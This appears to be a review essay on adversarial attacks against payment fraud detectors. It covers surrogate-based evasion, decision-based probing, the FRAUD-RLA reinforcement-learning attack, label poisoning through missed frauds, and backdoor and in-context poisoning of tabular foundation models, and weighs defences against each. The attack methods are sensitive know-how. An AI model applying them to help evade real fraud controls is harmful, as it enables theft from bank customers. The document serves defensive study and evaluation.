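Cartella and colleagues found that standard attack software can fail for a much simpler reason than poor transfer. Their main experiment used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. They trained an XGBoost model, which flagged 82 applications in the test set as risky, and then tried to get these accepted using three existing algorithms that need only a model's output.

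All three algorithms had a success rate of 0%. The software counted any score below 0.5 as acceptance, a threshold suited to two equally common classes. Fraud models are usually trained on data with few frauds and give low scores to nearly everything, so lenders and banks set much lower thresholds. The threshold here was 0.192, so the software counted an application that scored 0.275 as a success, although the lender would have rejected it. When Cartella and colleagues gave the algorithms the real threshold, all three succeeded every time. A bank that runs such software with its default settings could easily conclude that its detector is safe.

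But many of the successful examples were impossible. Depending on the algorithm, 2% to 87% of the values were unrealistic, such as a negative number in a field that can only be positive. The researchers added corrections that round whole numbers, remove negative values and choose exactly one option in each category. They also locked four fields that they assumed an applicant couldn't change, such as age and credit history. The success rate stayed at 100% with both changes. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

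These results probably don't apply to card payments. The attacker could still edit 16 of the 20 fields, far more than a card fraudster controls, and the mimicry results in *FRAUD-RLA* show how much control over the fields matters. The corrections also treat each field separately, so they wouldn't fix an impossible combination of count, total and mean.

The algorithms could also query the target model as often as they needed. When Cartella and colleagues tested a commercial system, they had only a surrogate to work with. The system gave 35 of the 44 altered frauds a lower score than the original, but accepted only 6 (14%). Changes that lowered the surrogate's score usually lowered the real score too, but not by enough for the fraud to be accepted. The researchers suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate next time. They kept the details of the system confidential, so it's hard to tell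 how typical the 14% is.

### Does fraud that fools one model fool another?

A much higher figure comes from Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*. They used a well-known public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression model, then altered the frauds it had caught with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction makes the model's error larger:

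x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J measures the model's error on the true label. With ε set to 2.2, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. Fok and colleagues then tested a random forest, trained on the same data, on the 36 altered frauds that had fooled logistic regression, and 34 of them (94%) fooled it too.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, interprets this as a sign that the two models learned shared decision boundaries, and concludes that combining different kinds of model is a weak defence. But 36 examples are limited evidence for that, particularly since Carminati and colleagues found only 16% transfer from a neural network to a random forest. The 94% also excludes the frauds that logistic regression still caught after the change. Of the just under 100 frauds in the test set, about a third fooled both models.

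It's also unclear whether anyone could make these payments. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced all the original fields except time and amount with 28 numbers, each a weighted mixture of the originals. Fok and colleagues describe their changes as subtle. In their worked example, the amount changed only slightly, from 19.73 to 17.53, but one of the mixed features went from −0.15 to −2.35. An attacker can't tell what kind of payment would produce that change, or whether any payment could change all 28 numbers as required, and Fok and colleagues didn't check whether such a payment was possible.

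The same example suggests why the transfer rate is high. The mixing method sets the average of each of the 28 features to zero, and the six that were furthest from zero in this fraud all moved closer to it. The change made the fraud more ordinary where it had stood out most, so almost any detector might give it a lower score. If this example is typical, the attack works more by mimicking ordinary transactions than by exploiting a quirk that two models share.

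Fok and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much of their 94% came from the size of the changes alone. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, a study of network intrusion detectors. With the largest changes on one dataset, surrogate-based attacks fooled XGBoost 65% of the time and random noise fooled it 26% of the time. For another model and dataset, noise did almost as well as the attack. The surrogates in this study were trained on the target's scores, so the attacks needed access to the real detector.

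### How far the data support these results

The synthetic frauds are the main weakness of the experiment by Carminati and colleagues. Bank staff helped design them to resemble real attacks, but the researchers added the same kinds of fraud to the older and newer datasets. The surrogate and the detector were therefore trained on the same kinds of fraud, which may have made them agree more than they would in practice. In the older dataset, only the honest payments were actually old. A real attacker with old data would be learning from frauds that criminals may since have abandoned, so the finding that old data works about as well as current data is probably too favourable to the attacker.

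Fraud was also unusually common in these tests. The planned frauds made up about 1% of payments, roughly the share the bank could review. If only 0.08% of payments were fraudulent, a bank with the same review capacity could check many more payments than there were frauds, so a detector of the same quality would probably catch a larger share of them. Carminati and colleagues add that real banks have more training data and retrain regularly, so the experiment may understate how well their detectors work.

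The public card dataset used in *Foe for Fraud* doesn't identify cards, so researchers can't link a customer's payments or compute new aggregated features from them. Experiments on it therefore can't show whether a real sequence of payments would produce the altered values.

The 2020 experiment took both datasets from the same bank, so it didn't test whether a surrogate trained on one bank's customers works against another bank's detector. Carminati and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. A single leaked dataset would be far more dangerous if it helped attackers against many banks.

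## What can an attacker learn from approvals and declines?

An attacker with no leaked data can still learn from whether the bank approves or declines each attempted payment. In one set of simulations, a few hundred of these responses were enough to get nearly all later fraud past a neural network, while several thousand barely helped against a random forest. Real fraudsters would find it harder to collect that many responses, since they can lose a card after a failed attempt.

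### Scores, reason codes and bare decisions

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) calls an attack score-based if it uses the model's numerical output, and decision-based if it uses only the final class. Suppose the £240 phone order scores 0.62, a £200 order scores 0.57, and the threshold for declining is 0.50. An attacker who sees the scores learns that a smaller amount helps, and roughly by how much, but one who sees only the decisions gets two declines and can't tell whether the change helped.

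Versions of Proofpoint's email protection software up to September 2019 leaked their scores in email headers. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could collect these scores, train a copycat model on them, and use it to write malicious emails that scored better. The entry doesn't report that any criminal did this. Shoppers don't normally see a fraud score, but a bank could reveal one in a careless error message.

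Reason codes reveal less than scores. According to Stripe's *Declines*, when an issuer declines a card, the payment processor Stripe sends the merchant a code for the cause, such as insufficient funds or a lost or stolen card. A thief who sees "insufficient funds" learns that the card is live. A code for suspected fraud would be direct feedback on the detector, so Stripe tells merchants to show the customer the same message as for a generic decline.

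A decline that comes without a reason may be due to the score, a hand-written rule, a blacklisted email address or an empty account, so an attacker who always blames the score will sometimes be wrong. Approvals are ambiguous too, since the issuer may still block the card later.

### What a failed attempt costs

Most research on decision-based attacks counts the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for security systems, where a flagged query can get the attacker's account suspended. They propose:

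cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the system flags, c₀ is the small cost of each query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of each flagged query.

The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. In a 100-storey building, halving the range of possible floors with each drop takes about seven drops but may break several eggs, while going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but may take a hundred drops.

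In tests on an image classifier, 50% to 84% of the queries made by existing attacks were flagged. The most efficient attack made a median of 328 queries, 244 of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks and cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, sometimes by making many more unflagged ones. One version cut flagged queries by less than half and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the approach to any relative weighting of flagged against unflagged queries.

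Even an improved version of the attack that triggers the fewest flags would still trigger about 100 for every image. A card fraudster with the same results would lose about 100 cards for each successful fraud. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

The formula needs some changes for payments. An approved payment can earn the attacker money, so c₀ may be negative. But the payment also changes the card's aggregated features, so the next approval or decline may reflect a different boundary.

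### An attack that learns while it steals

Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA to learn a method it can reuse on other cards. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

The attacker first sees the known features x_k of a payment. A small neural network turns these into a probability distribution over the controllable features x_c. The attacker draws one set of values from it and submits the payment:

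x_c ~ N(μ(x_k), Σ(x_k)), reward = 1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u)

The network outputs the features' average values μ and their covariance Σ, which sets how far the features vary and how they vary together. The detector's decision f is 1 for a block and 0 for an approval, and the reward is 1 if the payment is approved. Proximal policy optimisation makes the outputs that led to approvals more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the network. The attacker can use a wide distribution to try many kinds of payment, or a narrow one to repeat what has worked.

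Lunghi and colleagues treat this as a one-step decision problem. Each payment is a complete episode with its own known and unknown features. The program therefore learns what to submit in general, but it doesn't plan a series of payments on one card.

The researchers tested FRAUD-RLA on three datasets. One contained artificially generated card payments and kept meaningful features, including aggregates for each customer and terminal. For that dataset, the table compares FRAUD-RLA's average success over all attempts so far with that of the best mimicry attack.

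| What the attacker controls | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| All features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| All except the history features, which are unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| All except the history features, which are unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

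The last two rows are the most realistic. These averages include the early failures, so they understate how well the attack works once the attacker has learned. Against the neural network, the attacker failed about 60 times in the first 300 attempts and only about 10 times in the next 700, so nearly all the learning happened within a few hundred attempts. Yet on ordinary test frauds the network was about as good as the forest, catching 81% to the forest's 82%.

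The attacker still succeeded against the forest in only about 29% of the last 3,000 attempts. Learning did help when the attacker controlled every feature. The attacker then succeeded in about 88% of the last 3,000 attempts, slightly more than with mimicry, but failed in about 630 of the first 1,000. An attacker with a sample of genuine payments would have done better to use mimicry from the start.

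The second dataset was the public set of European card payments from 2013. Most of its fields are mixtures of the original variables, so the researchers picked the controllable features at random. With a quarter of the features controllable and half unknown, FRAUD-RLA's average success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% against the forest and 96% against the neural network, compared with 34% and 26% for mimicry. The third dataset consisted of artificial clusters of points. On its easiest problem, with the same split of features, FRAUD-RLA succeeded 3% of the time against the forest and 96% against the network.

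### Could a fraudster make thousands of attempts?

Card testers do send requests in bulk. *Prefix Count Limits Can Increase First-Hit Discovery in Card Reissuance* (Faisal and Dibya, 2026) cites an incident in which criminals tested card numbers at more than ten requests a second and doubled a bank's normal traffic. At that speed, 4,000 attempts would take less than seven minutes. But those criminals wanted to know which card numbers were live, and that much extra traffic is easy to notice. FRAUD-RLA needs working cards and payments worth stealing, and its simulation gives the attacker a new payment every time, whatever happened to the last one.

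The simulation also leaves out limits on how often someone can pay, features with fixed categories such as merchant type, and the delay before investigators act. For reasons like these, Lunghi and colleagues say the attack poses no immediate threat to any real system. Its speed is probably the main concern, because it had learned most of what it needed against the neural network within 300 attempts. A gang with a few hundred working cards might manage that many if the bank didn't connect the attempts.

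The detectors were also unusual because Lunghi and colleagues balanced the datasets, making half of the payments fraudulent. They say this doesn't directly affect the attack, but it does affect the detector. On the generated data, the forest's precision was 95% and its recall 82%, which means it flagged about 4% of honest payments. A bank that can review only 1% of payments would have to raise the threshold and miss more fraud, so the experiment may understate the danger to a bank with the same model.

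The detector's one hand-written rule rejects a payment if any feature is among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. Taken literally, this rule would stop about 65% of honest payments if there were ten independent features, so no bank could use it. It may have blocked some attacks that would succeed against a real bank. But a real bank also has many rules and features that this detector lacked, and those could stop attacks that succeeded here. There is little other research to check these results against. In a January 2026 review, Lunghi and colleagues write that researchers have largely ignored attacks on card fraud detection.

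### Does it help to hide the score?

Hiding the score removes the most informative feedback and has almost no effect on honest customers. But attackers still see the decision, and *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) shows that they can do a lot with decisions alone. The simulated attacker in that paper knew the number, type and range of the features, and had 1,000 probes.

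One method collects accepted probes, then alters and blends them to make new attacks. A second concentrates its probes near the boundary between acceptance and rejection and trains a simple surrogate model on the resulting decisions. Against linear classifiers on ten datasets, the first method succeeded about 98% of the time on average and the second about 91%. Against random forests, the averages were about 90% and 73%.

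These figures understate how much secrecy would help in payments. None of the datasets contained payments, and the attacker could set every feature. Sethi and Kantardzic also counted any accepted input as a success, even if it would have been useless to a criminal. On three datasets, the linear classifier accepted at least 98% of the exploratory probes, so evading it was easy. The forest in FRAUD-RLA did much better against an attacker who couldn't see or set the history features.

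Hiding feedback also does nothing against an attacker who prepares with outside data. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing detectors with such attacks. The attacks combine transfer from a surrogate with semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones. If a few labels are enough, a fraudster might get them from their own approvals and declines.

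Unexplained declines hurt honest customers, who can't tell whether to try another card or correct a typing mistake. For some decline codes, Stripe advises only that the customer contact the issuer. A bank could limit the harm by explaining harmless causes, such as an expired card, and giving no reason when it suspects fraud. But then an attacker could take an unexplained decline as a sign of suspected fraud, unless other causes produce the same message.

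Delaying the response is harder, because a shop needs an answer at the checkout. A merchant that ships goods the next day could approve an order and cancel it later. This would slow the attacker's learning but annoy any honest customer whose order it cancelled. Lunghi and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work, so their results don't show how much it would help.

### Limits on attempts

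A limit on attempts works even if each approval or decline is informative. Suppose a bank blocks a device after three declines. FRAUD-RLA received about 60 declines in its first 300 attempts against the neural network, so an attacker would need about 20 devices to make the same attempts. The bank has to apply the limit to something the attempts share, such as the device, because an attacker who changes cards every time will never reach a limit on each card.

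Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* suggests limiting the number of cards on an account and the number of new customers from one IP address. It warns that filters using a single signal, such as the IP address, usually aren't enough. To spare honest customers, a merchant can allow the first payment attempt from an IP address without a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated software, then require one for the next several hours. Many people in an office or on a mobile network often share an IP address, so some honest customers would still have to take the test.

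A control can also fail because it works at the wrong level. The 2016 attack on Tesco Bank affected 8,261 accounts, and criminals took £2.26 million. Faisal and Dibya, citing the UK's financial regulator, report that transactions on replaced cards bypassed the fraud analysis because it worked at the account level instead of the card level.

The best results for linking attempts come from Stripe itself. Stripe says that its older models reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and that a new model then raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, gives the rates as 59% before and 97% after, a 64% relative increase. The new model uses recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant together.

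Neither source gives a false alarm rate, but false alarms are a problem. A rush of payments may come from card testing or from a marketing campaign, according to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*. Merchants that repeatedly retry failed payments can also look like card testers. Failing to stop card testing hurts honest customers too, because a merchant with many declines looks risky to issuers, which may decline more of its genuine payments even after the testing stops.

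The 97% figure probably wouldn't hold for an attack like FRAUD-RLA. Card testers typically make many small payments in a short time, but a patient attacker could spread a few hundred ordinary-looking purchases over several weeks.

### Spotting the search itself

Another defence is to look for signs that someone is searching for the boundary. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes keeping a history of queries and checking it for sequences that seem designed to produce an adversarial example. Attacks on images usually make many small changes to one picture, so their queries are unusually similar.

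Chen and colleagues also introduced query blinding, a way around their own defence. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the detector resets each time it catches a query, so it catches only a small share of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts can continue. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes that this family of defences is still vulnerable to black-box attacks.

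Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because a defender who wants to catch more attacks has to treat less similar queries as suspicious, which also flags more honest users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these defences. The trade-off may be worse for payments than for images, because thousands of honest people pay the same price for the same subscription every month.

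Sethi and Kantardzic tested a simpler version that blocks near-copies of known attacks. On average, it stopped 45% of the attacks from their first method, but it stopped none from the surrogate method on eight of the ten datasets, because those attacks were more varied. Its success against FRAUD-RLA might fall between these results, because FRAUD-RLA's payments vary a lot at first and become more alike as the distribution narrows. A bank might therefore recognise them only after the attack has begun to work.

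### Random thresholds

A bank can also make its answers less reliable by changing the threshold at random. Suppose it draws the threshold T for each payment evenly from the range t − w to t + w. A payment with score s inside that range goes through with probability:

P(s < T) = (t + w − s) / 2w

With t = 0.50 and w = 0.05, a payment that scores 0.52 has a 30% chance of approval, so an attacker now learns little about where the boundary is from one answer. To tell a 50% chance of approval from a 60% chance, the attacker needs roughly 100 attempts, which is a lot if each decline means losing a card.

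Two studies support using randomness as a defence. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to random forests during training and use, and reported better robustness on intrusion and spam data. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) randomised the accept-or-reject answers to mislead an attacker who learns from probes, and demonstrated the effect on a synthetic dataset with two features.

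Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, object that an attacker can try again. If a detector catches an input with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it catches all N tries is p^N. A fixed threshold of 0.50 would always block the payment that scores 0.52. The random threshold blocks it 70% of the time, so the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

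Lucas and colleagues assume that queries are cheap and carry no risk, which isn't true of stolen cards. Here the attacker would lose about two cards, on average, before the first success. Still, a bank could draw the threshold once for each card and keep it, so that retrying a card wouldn't give the attacker a new draw. In image experiments, Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the randomness in a similar way stopped repeated attempts from making the defence less effective. A fraudster with many cards would still get a new draw with each one.

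Randomness also helps only for scores near the threshold. A fraudster who can get the score below 0.45 succeeds every time, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that inputs which work for a moderate number of random choices often work for new ones too. An honest payment that scores 0.47 would always pass with the fixed threshold, but the random one would decline it 20% of the time. If the bank draws the threshold once for each card, customers whose cards drew a low one would keep having such payments declined until the bank drew a new one.

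## Can fraudsters corrupt the data from which a detector learns?

Fraudsters can corrupt a detector's training data without breaking into the bank, because a fraud that nobody catches is labelled as an honest payment. In a detailed simulation of this attack, simulated criminals who knew almost nothing about the detector stole tens or hundreds of thousands of euros from 30 victims in two months. It's less clear how much the corrupted data helped them, because they were also good at simply evading the detector.

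### How a missed fraud becomes a training example

Suppose a criminal takes over an online bank account and sends €300 to someone the customer has never paid. The transfer scores below the threshold and the customer doesn't notice it. The bank immediately adds it to the account's history h as part of the customer's normal behaviour. If the criminal sends €400 to the same recipient a week later, the aggregated features show a familiar recipient and an amount only €100 above the last one.

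The model f changes later, when the bank retrains it on recent payments. Suppose one branch of a decision tree holds ten past payments, nine of them fraudulent, so the tree estimates a 90% chance of fraud for similar payments. If ten missed frauds are added to that branch, mislabeled as honest, the estimate falls to 9 in 20, or 45%. Frauds that the bank would have blocked may now go through, and each one adds another wrong label. The same ten frauds would hardly change the estimate in a branch that already held thousands of honest payments.

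### Edited labels, late reports and false reports

The criminal in this example has to get each fraud past the current model, and the bank itself then mislabels it as legitimate. An insider who can edit labels has a much easier job, because they can relabel frauds that the bank has already caught.

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) tested data poisoning on insurance claims. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes the attack as random label flipping. Recall fell from 88% to 47% and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. These figures are rough at best, because together with the reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, they imply that fraud made up about 8% of the claims before the attack and 20% after it. Either the test data changed or one of the numbers is wrong. An insurer would also notice such a large fall in accuracy, whereas someone poisoning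 a bank's data through missed frauds wants to avoid any noticeable change.

When a fraud is reported late, the payment stays labeled as honest until the report arrives. If a bank retrains every two weeks and the report arrives after five weeks, two or three versions of the model will have been trained with the wrong label. The bank can then correct the label, and the payment helps the next version catch similar frauds. A bank could also keep recent payments out of the training data until most reports have arrived, but its model would be slower to adapt to concept drift. Neither approach helps with frauds that nobody reports, though random audits might find some of them.

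If a cardholder disputes a purchase they really made, the bank may record an honest payment as fraud, and the next model may give similar honest payments higher scores. Someone could do this deliberately to cause false alarms, but they would have to file a dispute for every wrong label.

Research on malware shows that attackers can corrupt training labels by fooling the software that assigns them. Malware detectors often learn from labels supplied by antivirus software. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), attackers made samples that the antivirus software labelled wrongly, and detectors trained on those labels then misclassified chosen targets. Banks similarly get labels from fraud reports, but a false report comes from an identifiable customer, and a bank can investigate someone who files many of them.

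### A two-month attack on six detectors

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated poisoning through missed frauds, using real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly synthetic frauds. They trained six detectors on data from 2014–15 and attacked them over the last two months of that data. They retrained the detectors every week in some runs and every two weeks in others.

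As in the evasion experiment by Carminati and colleagues, the simulated attacker uses malware to see the victims' past payments, proposes transfers that resemble them, and checks these with a surrogate model trained on the bank's older data. If the surrogate flags a transfer, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, until the amount is too small to be worth stealing. After the bank retrains its detector, the attacker starts another round with more and larger transfers. Once the detector flags a single fraudulent transfer, the bank freezes that victim's account and the attacker can no longer steal from it.

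Paladini and colleagues compared three strategies. The greediest let the amount rise by up to €5,000 from one round to the next, and the most cautious by up to €2,500. The greediest strategy usually made the most money.

The grey-box attacker knew the detector's features and how often the bank retrained it, while the black-box attacker knew neither. In both settings, the surrogate rejected about nine in ten proposed frauds, and the detectors accepted 49% to 83% of those the attacker submitted. Average thefts ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 per attack, or about €1,400 to €13,000 per victim. Knowing the features again brought no consistent benefit.

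The paper's summary reports that the bank detected 55% to 91% of these attacks, although the range starts at 53% in the detailed results. An attack counts as detected if the detector caught at least one fraud against the victim. The bank was less well protected than these figures suggest, because the attacker could already have taken a lot of money before the bank froze the account. In every setting with the random forest, half of the detected frauds came more than ten days into the attack.

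The detectors never caught the white-box attacker, who stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231.

The simulation favors the attacker by assuming that no victim ever reports a fraud the detector missed. A customer losing thousands of euros would probably complain within two months, and the bank could then freeze the account and correct the labels. The attacker also needed malware on every victim's device and a dataset from the same bank.

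### Did retraining help the attacker?

The stolen amounts grew by 21% to 128% a week in the black-box attacks. Retraining may have contributed by making the detector more tolerant, but the attacker planned to raise the amounts anyway, and the earlier thefts had already changed the victims' histories. The researchers didn't run the same attack on a detector that never retrained, so they couldn't measure the effect of retraining. Biarese's follow-up simulations also retrained the detectors every two weeks, so they can't isolate that effect either.

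Three facts suggest that the effect was small. Attackers with limited knowledge got only about 55 to 114 frauds into a dataset of roughly 476,000 transfers, by Paladini and colleagues' measure. The detectors gave recent payments only somewhat more weight than older ones, with a payment from two months earlier counting 72% as much as a new one. The forest's trees were at most five splits deep, and XGBoost's at most two, which makes it hard for a model to memorise a few odd payments.

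Retraining every week instead of every two weeks also made no substantial difference in most cases, although more frequent retraining might be expected to help an attacker who depends on it. The exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where the attacker stole €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks. This is the study's best evidence that retraining itself can help an attacker. For the other detectors, most of the money probably came from plain evasion and the altered account histories.

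### Training on artificial frauds

The defence that Paladini and colleagues propose is a form of adversarial training. A thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and times, but normally sends the money to a new recipient and connects from a different device. The bank can therefore make its own examples of stealthy fraud:

1. It trains a detector in the usual way.
2. It picks genuine payments at random and keeps the amount and time, but changes details such as the recipient's account, the IP address and the online session.
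3. It recomputes the aggregated features from the customer's history and scores each altered payment.
4. It keeps the altered payments that the detector misses, labels them as fraud, puts them in place of the originals, and trains the detector again.

In one example, a transfer of €3,100 at 18:03 keeps its amount and time, but its destination changes from Italy to Spain and the customer's internet provider changes too.

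The table shows the average amount stolen across the three strategies, in thousands of euros, with retraining every two weeks. The active-learning detector combines a random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that flags payments unlike those it has learned to reconstruct.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, with defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
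| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

According to the paper's introduction, the defence cut thefts by 31.89% to 95.55% when the attacker had limited knowledge. But in the detailed results, 31.89% is an increase in thefts, in one black-box attack on the active-learning detector. For the other five detectors, thefts fell by 44.75% to 100%. XGBoost stopped every theft in four of its six black-box and grey-box tests.

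The active-learning detector was the exception. Thefts under it fell by 13% to 71% in the other five tests with retraining every two weeks, but rose by up to 38.70% in some tests with weekly retraining. It may have had less room to improve, since it was already one of the two best detectors without the defence.

White-box attackers, who knew about the defence, still got every fraud they submitted past the detector, except in one run against XGBoost where they found nothing to submit. But they found fewer frauds that would work, so thefts fell by between 18.12% and 84.26%. The defence therefore doesn't depend on secrecy, although an attacker with a copy of the neural network could still steal more than €300,000 on average.

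Most of the benefit came from catching the first fraud against each victim. If the detector missed that fraud, later thefts often grew as fast as before, and sometimes faster. Paladini and colleagues suggest that their artificial frauds are too general to represent an attacker's later, larger transfers.

The defence also increased false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the detector. The detectors already flagged between 4.4% and 9.4% of honest payments, so even the smallest possible increase would add about 6 false alarms per 1,000 honest payments, more than half of a 1% alert budget. A bank with that budget would have to raise the threshold, which would probably undo some of the improvement. The support vector machine and the active-learning detector also became worse at recognising ordinary fraud.

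The results probably overstate how well the defence works, for two other reasons. First, the researchers chose how many artificial frauds to add by testing on frauds from their own simulated attack, and a real bank wouldn't have those frauds to test on. Second, both the attacker and the defender filled in the recipient and connection details at random, so the artificial frauds closely resembled those in the attack. Malware that makes payments from the victim's own phone would leave the connection details unchanged, so the detector would have fewer differences to detect.

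### Why filters miss ordinary-looking fraud

A bank could instead try to remove the poisoned examples before training, which researchers call data sanitisation. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes several methods. Outlier filters remove examples that lie far from the rest. RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) removes examples that make the model less accurate. Other methods use a small trusted dataset to guide training.

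Paladini and colleagues tested two outlier filters, and neither helped consistently. Depending on the filter and the detector, average thefts by attackers with limited knowledge fell by as much as 32% or rose by as much as 46%. The researchers attributed these changes mostly to the random choice of victims, even though they had averaged three runs. If chance can change the results that much, it may also explain the 31.89% increase for the active-learning detector. The large reductions for the random forest and XGBoost are much harder to attribute to chance.

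The filters failed because the frauds weren't outliers. Suppose a customer usually sends about €800, and a thief sends €850 at a normal time of day. A legitimate €6,000 payment for a new roof is much further from the customer's average. A filter strict enough to remove the fraud would also remove the roof payment, along with many other unusual but legitimate payments. The model needs those examples to learn not to flag similar payments.

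With RONI, the problem would be that about 100 wrong labels among 476,000 transfers hardly change the overall accuracy, so removing any one of them would make no measurable difference. The damage would also be concentrated on 30 of the more than 58,000 customers.

Attackers can also design poison to evade a particular filter. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes malware research in which the poison must resemble harmless software, and two algorithms designed to get past a common outlier filter.

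### Models that read their examples at prediction time

Tabular foundation models don't need retraining. Developers train them once, mostly on artificial tables, and the user gives them a table of labelled examples, called the context, along with the new row to classify. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version of one such model, TabPFN, could handle about 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3 can handle up to a million. A million rows could include many of a bank's recent payments.

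Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFN works roughly like a weighted vote:

P(fraud) ≈ Σ aⱼyⱼ

Here yⱼ is 1 if row j of the context is labeled fraud and 0 if it is labeled honest. The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for rows the model treats as similar to the new row. Another model, TabICL, behaves more as if it compared the new row with the average fraud and the average honest payment. With either model, someone who can add a row very similar to the new one, but with the wrong label, may be able to change the answer.

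Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this by adding exact copies of a row, with the wrong label, to the context. Across 30 datasets, a single copy reversed a correct prediction for that row 53% of the time with TabICL and 65% with TabPFN. In one of the datasets, the public set of European card payments from 2013, one copy among 2,400 rows reversed 55% of the correct predictions with TabICL and 63% with TabPFN, and three copies reversed all of them. The card-payment figures come from only 27 to 29 payments, of which at most five were frauds, so they mostly show that honest payments can be made to look fraudulent. Predictions for other rows hardly changed, so a bank that monitored only overall performance would notice nothing.

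Ordinary models had the same weakness when Alparslan trained them on the poisoned data. One copy reversed 98.7% of the correct predictions made by a random forest, 52% of those made by a form of gradient boosting, and 1.8% of those made by logistic regression. The forest's figure is probably so high because its default settings let the trees grow until they memorise individual rows. Each tree trains on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time, so most of the trees would have memorised the wrong label. The much shallower forest in the bank experiment would have been less sensitive.

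Foundation models mainly change the timing of poisoning. If the context comes from a live table, a wrong label affects the next prediction, and an insider can delete the row afterwards. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the table, recording the context behind each prediction, and checking for duplicates of the new row. The duplicate check found every poisoned row but also flagged 2% of ordinary rows, and it would miss a poisoned row that was similar but not identical to the new one.

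Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor instead, using data on network intrusions. They gave some context rows an unusual pattern and a harmless label, so that later attacks with the same pattern would look harmless. With 10 poisoned rows out of 2,000, TabPFN and TabICL classified 96% to 100% of the attacks with the pattern as harmless. Wrong labels without a pattern did little overall damage until they reached 20% of the context. Choosing genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the boundary between the classes had no systematic effect even at 20%.

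The backdoor never worked against XGBoost, but Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean data, so this doesn't show that XGBoost resists poisoning. The main version of the pattern set some features to ten standard deviations above their average. An outlier filter should catch that easily, unlike the ordinary-looking transfers in the bank experiment. A card fraudster might not be able to produce such a pattern, particularly in features computed from the card's history.

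The same paper also tests evasion, in which the attacker leaves the context clean and alters the row to be classified. The test assumes that the attacker can change every feature, which makes it a poor guide to payments, but the models can also fail under stricter rules. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) required altered loan applications to obey the rules of real data. An attacker with full access to the model and its context still reduced accuracy to 8.5% for TabPFN and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust conventional model.

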